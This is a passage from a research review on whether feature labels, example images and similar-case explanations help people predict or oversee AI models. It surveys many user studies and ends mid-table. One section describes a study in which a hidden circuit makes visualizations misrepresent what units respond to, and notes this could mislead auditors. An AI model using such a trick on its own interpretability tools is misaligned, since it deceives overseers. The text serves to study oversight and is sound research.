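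By their criteria, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promote a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". The true share could be quite different, because they chose the cutoffs partly by inspecting features and one criterion favours tokens with similar spellings. Their causal check is more convincing. They paired features that promote coherent tokens with features of matched size that don't, and switched off each one. In 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the model and layer, switching off the coherent feature had a larger effect on the score of its top token.

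Some of the other features may direct attention without matching any recognisable word. Labelling what triggers such a feature, or which words it promotes, would not describe this function, and a list of the texts that activate it would probably not reveal it either.

### Labels read from the direction itself

In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), Meng, Guo and colleagues train a language model to describe features without seeing any texts that activate them. They add a feature's direction to the model's activations while it processes a fixed prompt, and train its later layers to produce a label. The table shows three cases where the new labels differ from standard ones written from examples.

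| Top-activating texts | Label from examples | Label from the direction |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest token is always "forever" | lasting, enduring, eternal states | forever |
| Unrelated words that start with "gu", such as "guarana" and "gucci" | Gu followed by letters or syllables | gu- prefix |
| The strongest token is always "lively", in texts about debates, music and places | energetic social activities and atmospheres | lively atmosphere |

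The difference matters for "forever" because someone reading the standard label would expect the feature to respond to "eternal" too. The two "gu" labels mean almost the same thing. For "lively", the label from the direction is closer to the word in the texts, but it still mentions an atmosphere, which doesn't obviously fit a debate.

In the "forever" case, an auditor who read the examples would notice the same word in every passage, but the model that wrote the label replaced it with a broader idea. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a more serious error of this kind. A standard label described a feature as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts written to fit the standard label did not activate the feature. Another label mentioned instructions for web development, but the feature was specific to the programming language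 Dart. Auditors need to see the original passages to have a chance of catching such errors.

Labels from directions also have a weakness, because the model that writes them learns from labels based on examples. Meng and colleagues' best version trained on 48,000 such labels and agreed with the standard labels for 52% to 80% of features, depending on the test set. These figures don't measure accuracy, because the model may have copied errors from its training labels and may be right where it disagrees with a standard label.

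The method can also describe two features together. For example, it produced "love of coffee" from one feature for love and enthusiasm and another for coffee. This could help explain a single activation, because a list of active features doesn't specify how they relate to each other. So far the evidence is a few examples the researchers selected.

### How much a description loses

*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually direct measure of what words leave out. It studies neurons from two visual areas in macaques: V1, which handles simple features such as edges, and V4, which handles combinations of shape, colour and texture. It uses "digital twins", artificial networks that predict how each recorded neuron would respond to an image.

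For each neuron, the researchers searched 1.2 million photographs for the 15 with the strongest predicted response. A language model wrote detailed captions for these photographs and condensed the captions into a short description, such as a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like shape. An image generator made new pictures from the description. The researchers adjusted each picture's size, angle and position to maximize the predicted response, and did the same with random photographs for comparison.

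In both areas, the best new picture for 96.1% of neurons produced a stronger response than 95% of natural photographs. Random photographs did this for only 8% to 9% of neurons. So for most neurons, a short description was enough to find a picture that produced a strong response, although counting only the best picture makes the test easier.

Top examples alone would not have shown what suppresses many of these neurons. Those with a high resting level of activity can also respond less than usual, and the photographs that suppressed them most had themes of their own. Pictures made from descriptions of these themes pushed 97.6% of such neurons in V4 into the bottom 5% of their range, but only 56.6% in V1. Features from the sparse autoencoders described earlier don't have this problem because their strengths can't fall below zero, but ordinary artificial neurons can.

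Lad and colleagues also tested whether descriptions preserve the similarities between neurons. They measured how similar each pair of neurons was using the neural responses to their preferred photographs, then using the photographs' visual content, captions, and so on. The table shows how well each measure correlated with the neural one.

| Basis for comparing neurons | V4 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual content of preferred photographs | 0.52 | 0.62 |
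| Detailed captions | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Short descriptions | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Visual content of new pictures made from the descriptions | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Predicted responses to the new pictures | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Describing the photographs in words lost some of the neural similarities, and turning the descriptions back into pictures recovered part of them. The visual content of the new pictures recovered slightly less than half of the loss in V4 and little more than a quarter in V1, where precise angles and spacing matter and are hard to put into words.

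The new pictures can't contain anything about a particular neuron that its description left out. The image generator may help by adding details that usually go with those described, such as the shine on an eye. If people can also fill in details when they read a label, the numbers for text may underestimate how useful the label is to them. But these descriptions were short paragraphs, much longer than most feature labels.

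The researchers haven't yet shown the new pictures to the monkeys. They also kept only neurons that the digital twins predicted well, which were 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4. The photographs came from ImageNet, which probably also influenced the models that wrote the captions and made the pictures, so the descriptions might work less well on other kinds of image.

### From faulty explanations to mistaken overseers

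Inspection can prove that a specific explanation is wrong. If a feature labeled "third-person singular verbs" doesn't activate on sentences full of them, the label is bad for any reader. It is much harder to estimate from such cases how often an overseer would make a mistake.

The percentages in these studies mostly give every feature equal weight, but an audit may depend on only a few features. The label "lasting, enduring, eternal states" does no harm unless the auditor has to predict the feature's response to a word like "eternal". An audit of refusals could fail if the dictionary had no good feature for refusals, even if it had thousands of excellent labels. An overseer might notice that a label doesn't fit the examples beside it, or might trust the label and ignore the examples. To find out how often each of these happens, researchers have to give the explanations to people or AI investigators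 and ask them questions with known answers.

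## Experiments in which people predict what a unit responds to

Most tests of this kind use image classifiers, probably because people can take in a picture at a glance. Participants see pictures that explain one unit and then predict how it will respond to other pictures.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested units of Inception V1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Each unit was a channel, which applies one filter at every position in a picture, and its response was the average over all positions.

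In a typical trial, a participant saw a set of nine photographs that activated the unit strongly and a set of nine that activated it very little. The participant chose which of two new photographs, shown between the sets, would also activate the unit strongly, then learned the right answer. In other trials, the two sets contained synthetic images, which a computer had generated to push the unit's response as high or as low as possible, but the two new images were still real photographs.

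Ten people familiar with such networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units. They chose correctly 92% of the time with real photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images. Without references, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in 84% of trials with photographs and 64% with synthetic images. They were also faster and more confident with photographs.

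The second experiment had 23 participants, 10 of them experts, and varied the number and type of reference images.

| Reference images | Real photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| One that activates the unit strongly | 73% | 65% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 91% | 72% |

Showing more images and including weakly activating ones both tended to help, especially with photographs. Photographs also did better in the two intermediate arrangements. Experts were no more accurate than other people, so relying on novices may matter less here than in studies of decision support.

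The averages hide large differences between units. For one unit, four of ten people chose correctly with synthetic images, but nine did with photographs. For another unit, it was the other way round.

The weakly activating images may be less useful for learned features. Some participants said they used these images to rule out one of the two new photographs. This works if the images at the bottom of a unit's range have something in common, which is possible for these units because their responses could be negative. A sparse autoencoder's feature activations can't be negative, so many images would have an activation of zero and probably nothing else in common. It might be more useful to show images that resemble the top examples but don't activate the feature.

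Borowski and colleagues designed the task to maximize performance. Out of 50,000 photographs, the correct one was among the 110 that activated the unit most, and the wrong one was among the 20 that activated it least. The real reference images came from the same two extremes of the same collection, which gave them an advantage over synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural inputs. That is reasonable, but an auditor may have to judge inputs from a different source than the examples, and a unit's top examples can suggest different patterns in different collections.

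### A picture computed as a summary

To make a synthetic image, a program usually starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase the unit's response. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general goal as finding the image x that maximizes

a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's response and R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural. Without some such restriction, the result is usually a noisy pattern that means nothing to people.

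A synthetic image is a computed summary, so it is closer to a prototype than to a named feature. The nine synthetic images in each set also had to differ from one another, which makes them a little like the several prototypes of one category in the varying abstraction model. But synthetic images are exaggerated, unlike most prototypes, which are averages. Borowski and colleagues found that synthetic images activated units about ten times as strongly as the top photographs. When they stopped the synthesis early, so that the images activated units only as strongly as the photographs did, the images hardly resembled anything meaningful.

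The synthetic images, like the photographs, had no labels, so participants had to work out for themselves what the pictures had in common. The gap between 92% and 82% is therefore evidence that examples helped participants more than one kind of pictorial summary did. It provides little evidence about whether examples would beat a good description in words.

### Different paths through the network

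In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) argue that a synthetic image can explain how a network handles photographs only if the network processes both in similar ways. They checked this with units in the last layer of Inception V1, where each unit stands for a known class, such as cats.

For each earlier layer, they compared the activations produced by a synthetic image of a class with those produced by photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 on average and two photographs of different classes would score 0. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, which means that a synthetic cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The scores rose only in the last third.

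This may help explain why people did worse with synthetic images, but the check covered only last-layer units, whose synthetic images pass through the whole network. Most units in the human experiments were in earlier layers.

The researchers also showed that someone could exploit the difference. They added a small circuit to the network that distinguishes synthetic images from photographs. One unit then responded to feathers in photographs, but the synthetic image made to activate it showed a doughnut. Doing this to every unit in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could in principle use this trick to mislead an outside auditor.

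The pictures that activate a unit most and least may also fail to show how it responds to other pictures. Suppose two units respond to the amount of red in a picture. One is almost fully active once 10% of the picture is red, and the other barely responds until 90% is red. An all-red picture activates both most strongly, and a picture without red activates both least, so someone who saw only these pictures couldn't tell the units apart. Yet a half-red picture would strongly activate only the first. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, without strong assumptions about a network, knowing which pictures activate a unit most and least can't guarantee even a rough prediction of whether a new response will be nearer the top or the bottom of the unit's range.

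This also applies to real photographs if they all come from the ends of the range, so it is a reason to add examples from the middle rather than to prefer photographs to synthetic images.

### Hiding part of a photograph

A person can recognise the kind of picture that activates a unit without knowing which part of the picture causes the response. If the photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show dogs, the unit may respond to the whole face or only to the eyes. Supporters of synthetic images argued that these images isolate the part that causes the response, whereas photographs nearly always show eyes and faces together.

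Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim on 18 units of Inception V1. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a plain square. The square was placed where it reduced the unit's response most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

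Five groups of 50 crowd workers each saw a different kind of reference image.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 68% |
| Real photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important part | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

All four kinds of reference image helped a little, but the differences between them were not significant. The large advantage of real photographs in the earlier task disappeared, and synthetic images were not especially helpful for revealing causes. The mixture of the two is particularly relevant to oversight because it combined examples with a computed summary, but people did no better with it than with either alone.

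Participants could beat chance without reference images by using a simple strategy. Choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible would have been right 63% of the time, as would choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area. Without a control group, researchers might have credited the reference images with all of the 68%.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher. Scores tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the unit. A single large square may cover several important details at once, and other ways of changing the pictures might give different results.

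Newer methods produce better synthetic images. Fel and colleagues treat a picture as a combination of wave patterns, each with a magnitude and a phase, which determines how the pattern is positioned. Their method keeps the magnitudes at the average for real photographs and adjusts only the phases, which matter more for human recognition. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a test of these images, using the occlusion task, with 174 people and three networks, including a vision transformer. Participants chose correctly more often with the new images than with the older kind. This weakens any general conclusion about computed summaries from the earlier experiments, but it does not show that the new images work better than real examples.

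### Weaker responses and newer networks

Inception V1 was already old when these experiments began. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs with nine networks, including much larger and newer ones. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

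Real photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for all nine networks. The advantage is therefore not limited to one old network, though all nine were image models. With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, and the newest networks were no easier to understand than Inception V1.

For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task harder by keeping the same reference images but choosing new photographs with less extreme responses, starting at the 99th percentile. A photograph at that level would rank around 500th in a collection of 50,000, so the unit would still respond to it more strongly than to almost all the others. But accuracy fell sharply with real photographs as references and came close to chance with synthetic images. Accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

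The researchers found no sign in the distribution of responses that the very top photographs form a separate group, which might have explained why they were poor examples for the slightly weaker ones. The units that people understood well in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder versions. People seem to have learned from the top examples to recognise extreme cases, but not much about the unit's ordinary behaviour.

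Learned features can have the same problem. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features often have a clear focus when strongly active but are noisier when weakly active. One feature about space was also active on "shuttle" in a text that had nothing to do with space, and on "enterprise" in the name of an aircraft carrier. An auditor who saw only the top examples, or only the label "space travel", would probably not predict either response.

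Human tests are too expensive to cover many units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of Inception V1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. A language model can write labels at a far lower cost per feature, but this doesn't test whether people can use the labels.

### Learned features shown by examples

The experiments described so far explained single units of a network, not learned directions. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared units with learned directions in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, using 481 participants. For each unit or direction, participants saw nine photographs that activated it strongly and nine contrasting ones. They then chose which of two new photographs shared the pattern in the strongly activating set.

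The learned directions came from non-negative matrix factorization. Like a sparse autoencoder, it describes each activation as a weighted sum of directions, but neither the weights nor the entries in the directions can be negative. For each of 80 units per network, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated the unit most and learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those photographs. They tested the direction that was most often the strongest.

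People were better at recognising what learned directions respond to than what units respond to, especially in deeper layers. This is good evidence for using learned features, but no evidence for labels, because participants saw only examples. An overseer can use both ideas by choosing features from a dictionary and explaining them with examples. But the small dictionaries in this experiment were built around particular units, so the results may not carry over to an autoencoder with millions of features.

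The study also casts doubt on some earlier comparisons between networks. ResNet50 was easier to understand than the other network when the comparison used learned directions, but using single units hid this difference. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 spreads its features over more units, which makes each unit harder to interpret. The apparent lack of progress across the nine networks in the 2023 study may therefore be partly due to explaining them one unit at a time.

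Colin and colleagues identified a further problem in the usual task, a semantic confound, and added a control for it. Presumably, people can match the subject of the pictures and ignore the pattern the unit responds to. If the strongly activating photographs all show dogs and only one of the new photographs does, a participant can choose correctly without noticing that the unit responds to fur. Some of the 92% in the original experiment may have come from matches like this.

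### Two features of a vision autoencoder

In September 2026, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues published a small test that asked people for much more detailed predictions. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of image models and chose two features for a user study, both from a model's activations on photographs of birds. One responded to bare branches and the other to water.

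Participants saw five top examples for each feature. Each photograph had a grid of 16 squares, marked 0, 1 or 2 for how strongly the feature responded there. They described in their own words what the feature responded to, then filled in the grids for ten new photographs, five that strongly activated the feature and five chosen at random. Their score was the correlation between their numbers and the true ones, so 1 would mean a perfect match in pattern and 0 would mean no relation.

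Most people identified the branches and the water, but they were much less good at filling in the grids.

| Feature | People, average score | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Water | 0.63 | 0.88 |

A person can know that a feature responds to branches and still not know whether to score a square with one twig in the corner 0, 1 or 2. The earlier experiments would not have revealed this difficulty, because people only had to choose between two photographs.

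The language model, one of Google's Gemma models, saw only written captions for each square of the photographs, not the photographs themselves. It wrote a label from the captions and strengths for five photographs, then used the label and the captions of new photographs to predict the strengths in them. This comparison doesn't establish that a label works better than examples, because the people and the model differed in almost every other way too.

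Six of the 20 test grids contained only zeros, which makes a correlation impossible to calculate, so the researchers analysed these separately. Seven of the 16 people included in the analysis recognised all or nearly all of these grids, and those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others. A precise description may help people notice when a feature is absent, or the more careful participants may have done both tasks better.

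The human scores are probably higher than people in general would get. Chiaburu and colleagues started with 21 participants and dropped those whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. That makes sense for their purpose, which was to check whether the automated score agrees with human judgment. But a test of how well examples explain a feature should also count the people who couldn't work the feature out. Two features with such obvious themes also can't represent a whole dictionary. The study used only two because even these took people 25 minutes on average.

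### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to give people both labels and examples for the same feature and compare how well each helps them predict its responses. For language models, there is little evidence even on examples alone. Colin and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which a single author rated the interpretability of 162 neurons and learned features, using texts that activated them at different strengths. The features seemed much more interpretable than the neurons, but the author did not have to predict responses to new texts.

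A direct comparison would need four groups of people, shown labels, examples, both or neither. They would have to predict responses across a feature's whole range, including responses to texts from collections that didn't supply the examples. The test should also include inputs for which the label and the examples suggest different answers, such as the word "eternal" for the "forever" feature, whose label is too broad.

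## Experiments in which people judge a model's output with similar examples

An overseer often has to judge whether a single answer is correct, such as that a photograph shows a lorikeet or that someone's income is above $50,000. An explanation by example usually shows them a few stored cases similar to the new one. Studies comparing such cases with other explanations, most often input attribution, have had conflicting results. Much of the conflict seems to come from differences in which cases people saw and what information came with them.

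### Guessing what a classifier will say

The baseball study by Glasgow and colleagues comes closest to showing people the neighbours in a network's representation space. Their classifier used a network trained on all kinds of photographs to turn each picture into 4,096 numbers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then predicted from those numbers whether the picture was about baseball.

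The 149 participants went through three blocks of 20 pictures. For each picture, they gave their own answer, predicted the classifier's answer, and then learned what it was. One group saw only the pictures, while the other also saw each picture's four neighbours in the second and third blocks. The table shows how many of the 20 answers each group predicted correctly.

| Block | Picture only | Neighbours added after block 1 |
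|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

By the last block, the group with neighbours made 1.5 more correct predictions than the group without them, a difference too large to put down to chance. But the researchers had chosen the pictures so that the classifier was right about exactly 14 in every block. A person could therefore score 14 by labelling each picture correctly and always predicting that the classifier would agree. The group without neighbours never reached 14, so their attempts to guess the classifier's mistakes lowered their score overall. The group with neighbours ended up only 0.3 above 14.

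In ordinary use, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time. A person who always predicted that it would give the correct label would therefore score over 18 out of 20, and neighbours would have to be much more informative to improve that score.

The neighbours helped because a classifier tends to treat pictures with similar features alike. If a football picture has four baseball pictures as neighbours, the classifier may well call it baseball. Participants seem to have reasoned this way, since they generally did better than the other group on pictures whose neighbours mostly matched the classifier's answer, and worse on pictures whose neighbours didn't. They were slightly less confident than the other group, although more accurate.

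### Neighbours on a flat map

Glasgow and colleagues first reduced the 4,096 numbers to two with t-SNE, a method that draws a map on which similar items should end up close together. They then searched for neighbours by measuring distances on that map.

A flat map can't preserve all the neighbours in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose one picture has a value of 0 for every feature, and 4,096 others each have a value of 1 for a different feature and 0 for the rest. The first picture is the nearest neighbour of all the others, because each is at a distance of 1 from it and about 1.4 from the rest. On a flat map, at most five points can be closer to a central point than to one another, so the map would show the wrong nearest neighbour for nearly all the pictures.

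The four pictures that participants saw may not have been the four with the most similar activations. Many pictures had neighbours from the other class, and the map may have created some of these mismatches. The classifier used all 4,096 numbers, so neighbours chosen using all of them would probably have predicted its answers better. The study may therefore underestimate how much such neighbours help people predict a classifier's answers.

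### Losing sight of the right answer

People's own accuracy fell from 98.9% to about 93% when they saw neighbours, a little over one extra mistake per person in each block of 20. The drop was much larger for some pictures. For two of them, only 73% and 56% of the people who saw neighbours gave the right label, compared with 99% of those who didn't.

Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the pictures somewhat as the classifier did. This would fit the categorization experiments in which a close likeness overrode a correct rule. A more mundane explanation is that participants confused the two questions, which came one after the other with the same five pictures on screen. In either case, someone reviewing the classifier's output would have recorded a wrong answer for a picture that almost everyone gets right.

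A simple precaution is to ask people for their judgment before showing them the neighbours. Several of the other studies did this, mainly to measure how often people changed their minds. Asking first records the unaided judgment, though people may still abandon it once they see the neighbours.

### Two similar cases and the AI's record on them

Chen and colleagues asked 26 participants, most of whom had often used machine learning tools, to judge either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or which of five professions a biography described. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then again with an AI's answers on screen. Eight of these answers came with input attribution, and the other eight each came with two similar training cases. The AI was wrong about six of the 16 cases because the researchers had deliberately included many of its errors.

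| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Person with AI and attribution | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Person with AI and two similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

With the similar cases, people did better than people or the AI alone. Chen and colleagues call these figures exploratory, since each of the last two rows rests on 104 decisions per task. The improvement over people working alone was statistically significant for professions and narrowly missed significance for income. The AI was a random forest, and the researchers measured similarity directly on the inputs, such as age, hours worked, or the words in a biography, rather than on a network's activations.

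Participants thought aloud as they worked, which allowed the researchers to identify three routes by which people came to override the AI:

- They already had a strong view of the answer. One participant knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored the AI's prediction.
- They used their knowledge of the subject to find fault with the explanation, for example by deciding that a supposedly similar person was at a different stage of their career.
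- They noticed a sign that the AI was unreliable on this kind of case.

Attribution often interfered with the first route. In the biographies it appeared as coloured words, and some people scanned the colours instead of reading the text. On the second route, it led people to argue about exact weights, and a few rejected correct answers because they disagreed with a minor detail. Very few noticed any sign of unreliability in the scores. People could more easily set the similar cases aside until they had formed their own view, and the cases were a very clear warning when the AI had been wrong about both.

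### How much came from the outcomes

This warning makes the comparison unfair as a test of examples. It came from the true answers and AI answers shown with the similar cases. The attribution scores came with no such information. The warning would have been useful even if the cases had explained nothing about how the AI reached its answer.

Chen and colleagues report enough detail to estimate how much this mattered. The table combines both tasks and covers only the decisions the AI got wrong.

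| What participants saw | Decisions | Right when working alone | Right with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar cases, AI wrong about both | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| Two similar cases, AI right about one or both | 55 | 23 | 14 |
| Attribution | 78 | 31 | 16 |

When the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, people resisted its new error 87% of the time. They did so in 25% of the other decisions with similar cases, close to the 21% with attribution. In these last two rows, many people who had been right on their own accepted the AI's mistake. The rows contain different decisions and the numbers are small, but most of the protection against overreliance seems to have come from seeing the AI's past errors.

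In this study, whenever the AI was wrong about both similar cases, it was also wrong about the new one. Someone who accepted the AI's answer unless it had been wrong about both similar cases would have scored 75% on the income task without thinking about the people described, while the participants scored 71.1%. Copying the nearest case's true answer would have scored only 63% on income and 60% on professions, so participants must have used a better method than that.

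Some participants did learn from the content of the examples. One correctly rejected the answer "teacher" after noticing that the biography mentioned the same sort of art venues as two biographies of professors. But this participant still needed to know that the two people were professors.

To separate the two effects, researchers would need to show one group similar cases without their outcomes and another group the outcomes without the cases, perhaps as a note that the AI was wrong about the two nearest cases. An auditor who retrieves five passages about pop songs also sees cases without outcomes, so Chen and colleagues' result is a poor basis for predicting how well the auditor will do. The result does suggest storing the model's outputs with the passages, along with the correct answers where these are known.

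Participants' preferences didn't predict which explanations helped them. Eleven preferred attribution and ten preferred the similar cases, but seven of the eleven who preferred attribution had done better with the similar cases. *Evaluating Explainable AI* likewise found that people's ratings of explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped. It compared five methods on text and tabular data, and few had a clear effect. An attribution method helped people predict a model's answers on tabular data, and a method based on prototypes helped them predict the model's answer after an input was changed.

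### Pictures from the predicted class

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to accept or reject an image classifier's labels for photographs, without revealing the classifier's past errors. Half judged labels for photographs of all kinds of things, and the other half judged labels for dog breeds. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence in its label. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw three neighbours.

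The researchers chose the neighbours from training pictures that belonged to the predicted class, taking the three whose activations in the classifier's last convolutional layer were closest to those of the new photograph. So if the classifier predicted "lorikeet", all three neighbours were real lorikeets, and they couldn't show where the classifier had gone wrong before.

| Explanation | All kinds of things | Dog breeds |
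|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heatmap from GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap from Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The first two heatmaps mark the parts of the photograph that mattered to the classifier. The third marks only the most prominent object, without using the classifier, yet people did about as well with it as with GradCAM. People shown neighbours did best on general photographs, significantly better than those shown GradCAM or the third heatmap.

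This advantage is more impressive than it looks because all participants saw a short definition of the predicted label and three random training pictures of that class before every question. When the label was lorikeet, for example, the people with neighbours gained from seeing similar lorikeets, beyond what everyone learned from the random ones. If the photograph actually showed a bee-eater, even the closest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. When an animal was partly hidden, a similar picture could help people confirm a correct label that the classifier had given with low confidence.

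On dog images, however, participants who saw the neighbours did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence score. When the classifier confused two breeds that look almost the same, the neighbours from the wrong breed looked like convincing evidence for its answer.

This result depends on the mixture of pictures. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had ordinary errors, and a third were adversarial, altered slightly to make the classifier fail. Rejecting every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group managed on dogs. The researchers then estimated accuracy for unaltered photographs, with correct and incorrect labels in their natural proportions. On dogs, people shown neighbours scored 82.9% by this estimate, slightly above the 81.1% from automatically accepting labels above a set confidence level. The other groups scored below the automatic rule.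 So neighbours may help people judge everyday dog pictures but make them easier to fool with altered ones.

The researchers repeated the test on general photographs with 11 machine-learning experts. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%. These experts understood the methods well, so the advantage of seeing neighbours may not be limited to novices, but the groups are too small to show much more than that.

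In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues compared neighbours with GradCAM heatmaps and labelled concepts from inside the network. They studied 501 people who judged an AI's identification of mushrooms, and also found that neighbours improved decisions most overall, though results varied from one mushroom to another. Explanations of all kinds seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong answer or trust a correct one, and the same method may do this for one picture but not the next.

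### Showing the alternatives

The trouble with similar breeds suggests that showing examples from more than one class might help. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with photographs of birds. One group of 33 people saw five neighbours from the class the AI had chosen. Another group of 27 saw one neighbour from each of the AI's five most likely classes, so if the AI's answer was "Caspian tern", they also saw the four next most likely birds.

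| | Five from the chosen class | One from each of five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54.6% | 64.6% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Correct answers accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |

The alternatives made people more suspicious of both correct and wrong answers, but also better at telling them apart. People accepted correct answers 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones with one class, and 29 points more often with five.

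Whether this is an improvement in practice depends on how often the AI is wrong. The researchers used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, but their AI identified about 88.6% of the birds in the full test set correctly. If people behaved the same way on 1,000 ordinary pictures, they would catch about 31 more errors with the five-class display than with the other display, but they would also reject about 99 more correct answers. Their accuracy would be about 76%, compared with 83% with the other display and 89% if they accepted every answer. The five-class display would still be better for an auditor who loses much more from a missed error than from a false alarm, but probably not for a birdwatcher.

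An explanation can also include other classes by accident, because a search of all the stored pictures may return some that don't match the AI's answer. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues studied this with 136 people who identified birds, in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024). Some participants saw the three most similar pictures, without the names of the species. The researchers called this explanation correct if all three pictures belonged to the predicted species. For incorrect explanations, they chose sets in which at least two pictures belonged to other species.

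In one of their incorrect explanations, the AI identified a Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler, but the three nearest pictures were all Tennessee warblers. These pictures conflict with the AI's answer, but they give a reviewer the evidence needed to catch the error. In another, the AI correctly identified a Nashville warbler, but the nearest pictures showed three other species, which could lead someone to reject the correct answer.

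Morrison and colleagues found that incorrect explanations and people's expertise both influenced how people relied on the AI. But calling both warbler explanations incorrect obscures the difference between them. A system that removed every neighbour belonging to another class would prevent the confusion over the Nashville warbler, but it would also conceal the mistake about the Tennessee warbler. An expert might be able to tell which case they were facing, but a novice who saw only unlabelled pictures of small birds probably could not.

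### Examples without the AI's errors

In a larger experiment, similar cases did worse than attribution. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) had 782 people predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years and 561 predict whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants had said they knew more about the first subject.

For each of 32 cases, people made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction, and then gave a final answer. Depending on their group, the AI's prediction came with no explanation, one of two kinds of scores for the input features, similar cases, or a counterfactual showing what would have changed the prediction. The AI's confidence was high in some cases and low in others.

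According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin found similar cases less effective than attribution at getting people to rely on the AI appropriately. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to how the cases were chosen. Wang and Yin used only cases that the AI had classified correctly, so participants could never see it fail on a similar case. They also always showed one case from the class that the AI had predicted for the new case and one from another class, and the second may not have been very similar to the new case.

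This explanation fits the counts from Chen and colleagues' study, in which similar cases did little to prevent overreliance unless the AI had been wrong about both. It is still a guess, because the two studies also differ in their subject matter, their participants and how people worked. Wang and Yin's experiment had over 50 times as many participants, so it deserves more weight on whether similar cases help when they reveal nothing about the AI's errors. A bad choice of cases could still have hidden a real benefit.

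Two later studies also give little evidence that examples generally help more than other explanations. In one of them, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to decide on eight loan applications with various kinds of help. Attribution didn't make people more accurate than the other kinds of help, including similar cases. Only counterfactual explanations improved accuracy, mostly by encouraging people to accept correct predictions, although people found them harder to understand.

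Cau and Spano also describe an earlier experiment on stock trading. When the AI was wrong but highly confident, people relied on it more if they saw similar cases than if they saw attribution or rules. People may find a confident prediction especially hard to reject when it comes with a plausible precedent. In the dog-breed study, convincing neighbours also led people to accept wrong labels.

### Introducing professionals to an AI

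Nearly all these participants were judging things outside their work. *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 therapists on a task they knew well, assessing how stroke patients moved in videos of an exercise. An AI gave its own assessment and identified the features of the movement that mattered most.

In one condition, the therapists first explored similar patients as an introduction to the AI. By default, they saw five neighbours on a map of the network's early representations. For each neighbour, they could check how well the AI had performed and how much human therapists had agreed about the patient. The other condition had no such introduction. Every therapist worked on eight cases in each condition, and the AI was wrong about half of them. The table shows their scores on a scale where 100 is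 perfect.

| | Attribution only: alone, then with AI | Attribution and similar patients: alone, then with AI |
|---|---|---|
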